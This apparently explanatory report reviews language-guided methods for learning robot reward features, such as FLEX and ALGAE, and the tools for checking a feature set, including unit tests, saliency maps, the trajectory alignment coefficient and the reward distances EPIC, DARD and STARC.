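ALGAE can't remove a feature, yet it scored 0.95 when the only fault in the feature set was an irrelevant feature. One irrelevant feature does little harm by itself, because demonstrations can push its weight towards zero. A feature that is too narrow does more damage, because if it covers only the stove, no weight on it can make the robot avoid the kettle.

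The single query used the same language model as FLEX, but its scores varied widely, from 0.64 to 0.99. Much of FLEX's advantage therefore seems to come from splitting the job into separate questions.

The scenarios also favoured FLEX, since its designers built them around its three edits. Some of the listed scenarios are hard to tell apart. "Mask" and "mask, generalise" start from the same features and the same remark about the stove, yet only one needs a broader feature. The difference presumably lies in the objects present or in the reward the researchers fixed. A robot couldn't know from the person's words alone whether they mind the kettle.

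In a separate test with 105 trials of each type of edit, GPT-4o made the wrong decision or produced the wrong feature in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of masks. If these errors are independent, all three steps are right for about 83% of corrections, and five corrections in a row are all right only about 39% of the time. FLEX's scores are higher than this suggests, probably because some wrong edits barely affect behaviour and later corrections can repair others.

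### Corrections that build on each other

A robot in a home would receive many corrections, so the researchers also tested sequences of five, with a simulated Franka arm. In the coffee version, the person wants to protect all electronics:

| Stage | On the table | Correction | Edit the stage calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl, by mistake |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
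| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | Phone, no laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Generalise to electronics |

In the other two versions, the arm carries a lit candle among flammable objects or a bowling ball among fragile ones.

At stage 4, a robot that has a feature for the laptop but none for the phone still behaves correctly, because any path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone. The missing feature becomes apparent only when someone takes the laptop away.

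After each correction, the researchers tested the current feature set on all five stages. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and maintained its performance with further corrections. This suggests that GPT-4o usually broadened the laptop feature before anyone mentioned the phone. The alternatives needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated. They added spurious features, didn't broaden older ones, and fitted the latest stage while fitting the others less well.

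It is unclear whether the ALGAE baseline received the person's corrections in these comparisons. The FLEX paper says that the baseline used them along with the demonstrations, but also that the baseline's prompts exactly follow the original. In the original, Peng and colleagues gave the language model trajectories and a task description, but no remarks from a user. If the baseline never received the corrections, part of FLEX's lead comes from having them.

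### Real people's corrections

Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm through three such sequences, one with FLEX, one with ALGAE and one with the mask-only method. Five of them had little or no experience with robots. All the participants saw the robot's current path next to the ideal one and typed whatever they thought would help. The study ran in simulation for safety, because some of the alternatives made the arm move erratically.

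Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and not changing things they hadn't mentioned (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the mask-only method only for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could be due to chance.

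The researchers later combined these typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm. FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. The system therefore worked with ordinary people's phrasing, but nobody has yet used it to correct a physical robot and watched the robot respond.

The study also gave participants a fixed preference for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the ideal path on the screen. At home, people would have to notice for themselves that something was wrong, and they might want something that GPT-4o wouldn't expect.

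### What a remark leaves open

Many remarks concern weights as well as features. If a person says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX treats this only as evidence that the laptop matters. The feature set already covers the laptop, so nothing changes until the person gives new demonstrations. A larger weight might not help, because it cannot widen the laptop feature's 30-centimetre zone. None of FLEX's three edits is meant to widen it either.

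According to the FLEX paper, the system handles widely shared preferences much better than personal or surprising ones. Suppose a user has a waterproof phone and worries only about the laptop. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX would probably protect both devices, and the robot would make needless detours around the phone. FLEX also can't narrow a feature directly, so it would have to mask the electronics feature and add one for laptops.

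A robot can also ask the person about their preferences when it is unsure. When PLGA needs to explain a change in behaviour, GPT-4 gives each possible preference a probability. If the entropy of these probabilities exceeds 1, the system asks the person. For example, three preferences with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.6, so the robot uses the most likely one. If all three are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.1 and the robot asks.

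In a study by Peng and colleagues, 12 people found that stating a preference in their own words took less effort and was less frustrating than correcting a list of relevant objects. Robots that received these answers also did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. But asking helps only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. In the loose board example, GPT-4 might assign the laptop a probability of 0.9 and so not ask the person.

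Some properties are hard to put into words. The FLEX tests involved slow movements of rigid objects, and the researchers expect fast movements and soft materials to need other kinds of input. The LGA study raises a similar concern about relative position. A person who can't describe how gently the arm should set down a full cup may still be able to show it, so feature traces suit that case better than a typed correction.

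All the results in FLEX and GIFT come from GPT-4o, as do the masks in Masked IRL. That model dates from 2024, so the error rates may overstate how often a current model would make a wrong edit. But even a better model could not learn from "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" that the phone is waterproof.

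## How a feature set can be checked

Before a robot acts on a feature set, someone has to judge whether the set is good enough. That judgement involves five questions:

1. Does each feature compute what its name says?
2. Is anything the person cares about missing?
3. Is anything in the set irrelevant?
4. Are the weights right?
5. Does optimising the reward produce the behaviour the person wants?

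A set can do well on one question and badly on another. If a robot measures only path length, its one feature may be flawless, and the robot will still carry coffee past the laptop. The available tests also depend on where the features came from:

| | Hand-written code | Generated code | Taught network | Deep IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches its name | Unit tests | Unit tests that the model didn't write | Held-out traces, plots | No named features to test |
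| Nothing missing | Low β, matched trajectories | The same, plus comparing the robot's plan with a demonstration | Low β, matched trajectories | Checking which inputs the network receives |
| Nothing irrelevant | Weights near zero | Weights near zero | Weights near zero, moving unrelated objects | Moving unrelated objects, saliency maps |
| Right weights | Human rankings | Human rankings | Human rankings | Human rankings of the whole reward |
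| Right behaviour | Optimising the reward | Optimising the reward | Optimising the reward | Optimising the reward |

### A readable feature that is wrong

Suppose a user asks a language model for a feature based on the cup's distance from the laptop, and the model returns this constructed example:

```python
def laptop_zone(hand_pos, laptop_pos):
    # 0.3 above the laptop, falling to 0 at 30 cm
    return max(0, 0.3 - norm(hand_pos - laptop_pos))
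```

The code is short and sensibly named, and its comment describes the intended feature, but `norm` receives all three coordinates, so it measures straight-line distance instead of horizontal distance. When the hand is 0.4 metres above the laptop, the feature returns 0, while the intended formula returns its maximum of 0.3. The correct version differs only by a `[:2]` after each position.

With weights of −1 on length and −4 on this feature, path A gets a reward of −0.60 instead of −1.60 when the arm carries the cup at that height. Path B still gets −0.85, so the robot takes path A and carries the coffee over the laptop.

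A unit test runs a small piece of code on an input for which someone already knows the answer:

```python
def test_directly_above():
    laptop = array([0.0, 0.0, 0.0])
    hand = array([0.0, 0.0, 0.4])
    assert isclose(laptop_zone(hand, laptop), 0.3)
```

The faulty code returns 0 and fails, but this result depends on the hand's height. With the hand 1 centimetre above the laptop, the code returns 0.29, which a test with a little tolerance would accept. Whoever writes the test also has to know that the right answer is 0.3. The same code would be a correct version of the spherical laptop feature that Bobu and colleagues used in 2020, so the test settles an ambiguity in the word "distance". If the language model writes both the feature and the test, it may misread the word the same way in both.

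A monotonicity test needs no exact values. It moves the hand outwards and requires the feature to fall at every step:

```python
def test_falls_with_distance(height):
    laptop = array([0.0, 0.0, 0.0])
    values = [laptop_zone(array([x, 0.0, height]), laptop)
              for x in (0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3)]
    assert all(a > b for a, b in zip(values, values[1:]))
```

The faulty code passes at a height of 5 centimetres, where it returns 0.25, 0.19, 0.09 and 0, but fails at 40 centimetres, where it returns only zeros. A feature with the wrong sign would fail at both heights.

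The last test moves something that shouldn't matter and requires the value to stay the same:

```python
def test_ignores_bowl(feature, scene):
    before = feature(scene)
    scene["bowl"] = scene["bowl"] + array([0.2, 0.0, 0.0])
    assert isclose(feature(scene), before)
```

`laptop_zone` doesn't take the bowl's position as an argument, so a reader can tell without running the code that the feature can't depend on the bowl. Testing for this kind of dependence is useful for features that receive the whole scene. A variant of the test that adds a distant phone would expose the averaging in FLEX's code.

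Tests like these would also have caught errors in Eureka's sample reward without training a policy. The penalty for fast turning would fail a monotonicity test, and the measure of rotation would fail a test that compares a quaternion with its negative.

### The same tests on a network

All three tests use only inputs and outputs, so they also work on a taught network. A feature trace can serve as a monotonicity test, because the person intends the feature to fall along it. It takes almost no extra work to hold back a few traces from training and count how many pairs of states the network orders correctly. Exact values are harder to test, since traces don't specify how quickly the feature should fall.

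Passing a test is weaker evidence that a feature is correct when the feature is a network than when it is a formula. `laptop_zone` has two cases, inside the zone and outside it, and a few well-chosen inputs cover both. A network with thousands of parameters can't be divided into a few cases like this, so good results at 1,000 states are weaker evidence that it will be right at another state. Moving the bowl once to see whether the output changes isn't enough either, because the output might depend on the bowl only when the elbow is on the left.

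Deep IRL has no named features, so researchers can't check whether each feature matches its name. They can still test the whole reward in a similar way, for example by tipping the cup while holding everything else fixed and checking that the reward falls.

### Missing and irrelevant features

Evidence that a feature is missing has to come from a person, because testing the existing features can't reveal it. A low β is one sign. A more direct test is to find two trajectories that have the same feature values at every step but that the person ranks differently. If a robot measures only length and laptop proximity, carrying the cup upright and carrying it tipped along the same path make such a pair. No reward built on those two features can reproduce the preference. This test doesn't require a model of how noisily people choose, although it is worth asking the person more than once in case an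 answer was a mistake.

However, someone has to think of the pair. One could search in a simulator for trajectories that have the same features but different raw states, but most of the differences wouldn't matter. ALGAE avoided this problem in its experiments only by using the ground-truth features. For deep IRL, one would check whether the raw state contains the necessary information, since more training data won't help if, for example, nothing records how full the cup is.

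With varied demonstrations, the fitted weights of irrelevant features tend towards zero, but so can the weight of a relevant feature, such as a laptop penalty, if no demonstration triggered it. Before discarding a feature, it helps to check how much its value varied in the data, because the data give no reason to remove a feature whose value hardly changed.

### Saliency maps

A network that maps the raw state directly to reward has no feature weights to inspect. A gradient saliency map is a partial substitute, showing how much the reward would change, and in which direction, if each input rose slightly. Tien and colleagues used these maps to work out what their misidentified reward models had learned.

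In Reacher, the map showed that the reward rose as one component of the gap between the arm's tip and the target grew, when it should have fallen. For Itch Scratching, the map showed spuriously high weights on the commands to two joints, which matched the robot's tendency to turn the last section of its arm in a circle.

An input with a small gradient can still contribute a lot to the reward if it varies widely, as angular speed did in Reacher. Tien and colleagues therefore also plotted the range of each input over a trajectory from the trained robot. An input with a gradient of 0.1 that ranges over 50 units can add 5 to the reward, as much as an input with a gradient of 5 that ranges over one unit.

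To check a reward with saliency maps, a reader must know whether each input should raise or lower it. That is realistic for the 13 inputs in Reacher, but much less so for the 97 on Bobu and colleagues' arm. The maps also describe the network only at the states where someone computes them. In the feeding task, the learned and true rewards have the same gradient in front of the mouth, so a map computed there would not reveal any error.

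### Human rankings as a test of the weights

People who can't say whether a weight should be −4 or −6 can usually say which of two trajectories they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such judgements into a score for reward functions, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and requires no ground-truth reward.

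In the cup example, someone whose true weights are −1 and −4 prefers path B, then C, then A. The weights (1.5, −1.5), which reward extra length, rank the paths C, B, A. They order two of the three pairs correctly, so σ is 1/3. If the test includes only paths A and B, the same weights score a perfect 1.

The faulty laptop feature behaves similarly. With weights of −1 and −4 and the cup 5 centimetres above the laptop, it produces the right order and scores 1. With the cup at 40 centimetres, it produces the order A, B, C and scores −1/3. A low score doesn't show whether the problem is a feature's code, its weight or a missing feature. A tie may mean that the reward lacks the feature that separates the two trajectories. If the reward ties one of three pairs and orders the other two correctly, σ is 0.82.

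Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour. In their small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A robot arm can go wrong in many more ways, so 12 would probably be too few.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people set weights. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners received descriptions and pseudocode for the eight features of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and adjusted the weights to match an expert's preferences. All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20% of the time in the other group (p = 0.042).

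The groups were very small. If the reported standard error of 0.20 for the second group describes variation between its five participants, one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never. The study also assumed that the eight features were sufficient, so it tested help with choosing weights but not with finding missing features. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

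The same paper uses a smoothed version of the coefficient to train rewards directly. Testing a reward trained this way requires new rankings, because the training is designed to raise its score on the training pairs.

### EPIC: measuring the distance between two rewards

When a ground-truth reward exists, researchers can compare another reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is not a reliable comparison, because rewards with very different values can produce the same behaviour. Multiplying every weight by four doesn't change the best trajectory, and neither does potential-based shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward at each step.

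Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to ignore both changes. It has three steps:

1. **Remove the shaping.** For each transition, in which action a takes the robot from s to s′, replace the reward with

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

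The expectation E averages over an action A and two states S and S′, all drawn independently. Any φ cancels out.
2. **Correlate.** ρ is the correlation between the two rewards' values of C on a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The scale of either reward does not affect ρ.
3. **Convert to a distance.** The distance is D = √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

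If a reward depends only on the state the robot arrives in, the first step subtracts a constant, and EPIC reduces to a correlation. The faulty laptop feature shows how much the result then depends on the sample. For five hand positions 5 centimetres above the laptop, at horizontal distances of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, the faulty and intended features have a correlation of 0.997, so D is 0.04. Adding the same five horizontal distances at a height of 40 centimetres lowers the correlation to 0.56 and raises D to 0.47.

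Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance D between two rewards limits how much a robot can lose by optimising one instead of the other. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, γ is the discount factor, and K measures how well the sample covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If the sample leaves out any of those transitions, no value of K is large enough, and the bound no longer holds.

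The bound is also loose. When all rewards have a magnitude of about 1, no policy can lose more than 2 / (1 − γ), and the bound is tighter than that only if the distance D is below about 1/(8K). Even with perfect coverage (K = 1), D must be below about 0.125.

In practice, the distance predicted training results better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a maze where a point moves around a wall to a goal. They also designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it pays more than the goal does. The table gives the distance from the true reward for three kinds of sample:

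| Reward | Random actions | Expert actions | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Deep IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences when tested on only random or only expert actions, although it trains the worst policy in the table. Mixing the two exposes the flaw because the expert actions get the point around the wall and the random ones make it stray from the goal.

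Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned rewards and placing more trust in a large cluster of similar ones, because different methods produced similar results. That argument is weaker when the rewards share training data, since several networks trained on Tien and colleagues' feeding trajectories could all make the same mistake. EPIC may be more useful for comparing two versions of a generated reward, where a distance near zero would suggest that the revision changed nothing important.

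### Distances that account for how the robot moves

Because EPIC draws states independently, it also asks for the reward of impossible transitions, such as an arm jumping across the room in one step. A learned network has never seen such a jump, so its output there is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the first step with

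C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state the robot could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. The rest of the calculation is the same. The resulting measure, DARD, still ignores shaping but evaluates the network mostly on movements that could happen.

In a version of Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward trained on preferences with one trained directly on reward values. Training a policy on the preference-based reward led to a true return of 32.8. The other reward led to 82.3, almost the same as training on the true reward. With samples from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the preference-based reward (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). The DARD distance ranked them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, but such a small gap gives little indication of how much worse the resulting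 policy would be.

DARD needs a model of how actions change the state, and it relies on the robot moving the same way after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly with smooth rewards and short time steps. If all the transitions from a state have nearly the same reward, noise in the network dominates the comparison. This could be a problem for the laptop feature, which changes by at most 0.01 when the hand moves 1 centimetre.

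Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. In one version, the first step is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s, with later steps discounted, under some fixed policy such as acting at random. S′ is the uncertain next state after action a. Unlike the formulas for EPIC and DARD, this formula also ignores changes that shift reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. The next step divides each result by its overall size, and the last step measures the distance between the two scaled results.

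Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss under one reward when the other is used to choose between two policies. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss for every pair of policies, while a large distance means that the loss is large for at least one pair.

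Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. These environments had only 32 states, and the proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. In the continuous Reacher task, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 for the true reward and its exact opposite. The estimates still put all the test rewards in the expected order, so they are useful for ranking rewards but not for deciding whether a reward is close enough to the true one to be safe.

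All three distances compare whole rewards, so a large value doesn't show which feature caused it. In the laptop example, the comparison isolated the faulty code only because the reward consisted of that one feature.

### Do people notice errors when they read a reward?

Readable code helps with checking only if readers find the mistakes. No published study seems to have measured how often people spot errors in generated reward code for robots. The closest evidence is the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for a small grid world. The agent in this grid world has to eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty.

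Participants watched clips of 12 trajectories that an expert had supposedly ranked, then picked which of two rewards would serve the expert better. With only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the alignment coefficient, and 95% with an added plot of the rankings. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six people spent more time without the coefficient than with it and still chose worse.

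The comparison's design favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the same task measure that decided which reward was better, so the coefficient already reflected much of the answer. The researchers also picked pairs of rewards that were likely to mislead, for example because they differed in scale or looked sensible only when judged one step at a time.

Still, these rewards had only two variables, hunger and thirst, with no geometry and no bugs. Participants had to predict what a learning algorithm would do with a reward, which is harder than checking that a formula measures horizontal distance. A reader who knows what `laptop_zone` should compute can compare the code with a definite answer, and might do much better than 65%. But a real robot's reward has many more terms, and reviewers may skim code that looks plausible.

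### From testing to proof

Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE's reward programs as code that people can inspect and verify. GRACE checks each program by running it on expert and negative examples. The language model can also write a debugging function that prints intermediate values or logic checks over those examples, and the output is fed back to the model before its next revision. This comes close to testing individual features, although the model's code determines what gets printed. CARD runs each new program briefly to catch errors such as undefined variables. If a program fails, Sun and colleagues have the model write a new one instead of repairing it, because a repair might change the reward's logic.

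GRACE and CARD both test features on examples. A formal proof would cover every input, and it can be easy for a short formula. The correct laptop feature doesn't use height, so height can't affect it. It equals 0.3 minus a distance, cut off at zero, so it lies between 0 and 0.3 and never rises as the hand moves away horizontally. The first property can't be proved for the faulty version, because the hand at 0.4 metres is a counterexample. Automated solvers can search for such counterexamples in simple arithmetic code, but neither system uses one. Proving similar properties for a taught network is much harder, because its output depends on thousands of parameters.

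A proof only shows that the code matches a specification, which a person has to write. If someone specifies "distance from the laptop" but means horizontal distance, code that measures a different distance could still be proved correct. The proof also takes the laptop's position as given, so the feature can still be wrong if the camera gives the wrong position.

### What only the robot's behaviour can show

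Being able to read a feature's code helps most in checking whether the feature computes what its name says. A short program with a clear specification allows tests, and sometimes proofs, that a network doesn't. The code also helps in spotting irrelevant features because it shows which inputs they use, but it can't show whether the person cares about those inputs. A list of readable names may help someone notice that no feature measures the cup's tilt, if they happen to think of it. Printed weights are the least informative, since few people could tell from "−4" how far the robot will go to avoid a laptop.

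Even if every feature and weight looks reasonable, the combination can reward something unexpected. The bonus that made the robot hover by its coaster would pass any test that checks one state at a time. Optimisation also leads to states nobody thought to test, such as the spinning arm in Reacher. Training is also the only way to find out whether the reward gives the robot enough guidance to learn at all.

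When a robot behaves badly, the cause may be the reward or the optimiser. If a person can demonstrate the right behaviour, comparing the reward's scores for the demonstration and for the robot's behaviour helps to show which. Suppose the robot takes path A and the person demonstrates path B. If A scores higher, the reward is wrong. If B scores higher, the reward matches the person's choice and the optimiser failed to find the better path.

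Bad behaviour is stronger evidence that a robot has learned the wrong reward than good behaviour is that it has learned the right one. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A every time, so the error stays hidden until A is unavailable and the robot picks C, the worst option. Tests should therefore include scenes where the usual best choice is blocked. For the cup, that means closing off path B, moving the laptop and raising the arm to 40 centimetres. These tests should preferably be run in simulation, and with an empty cup the first time on the real desk.
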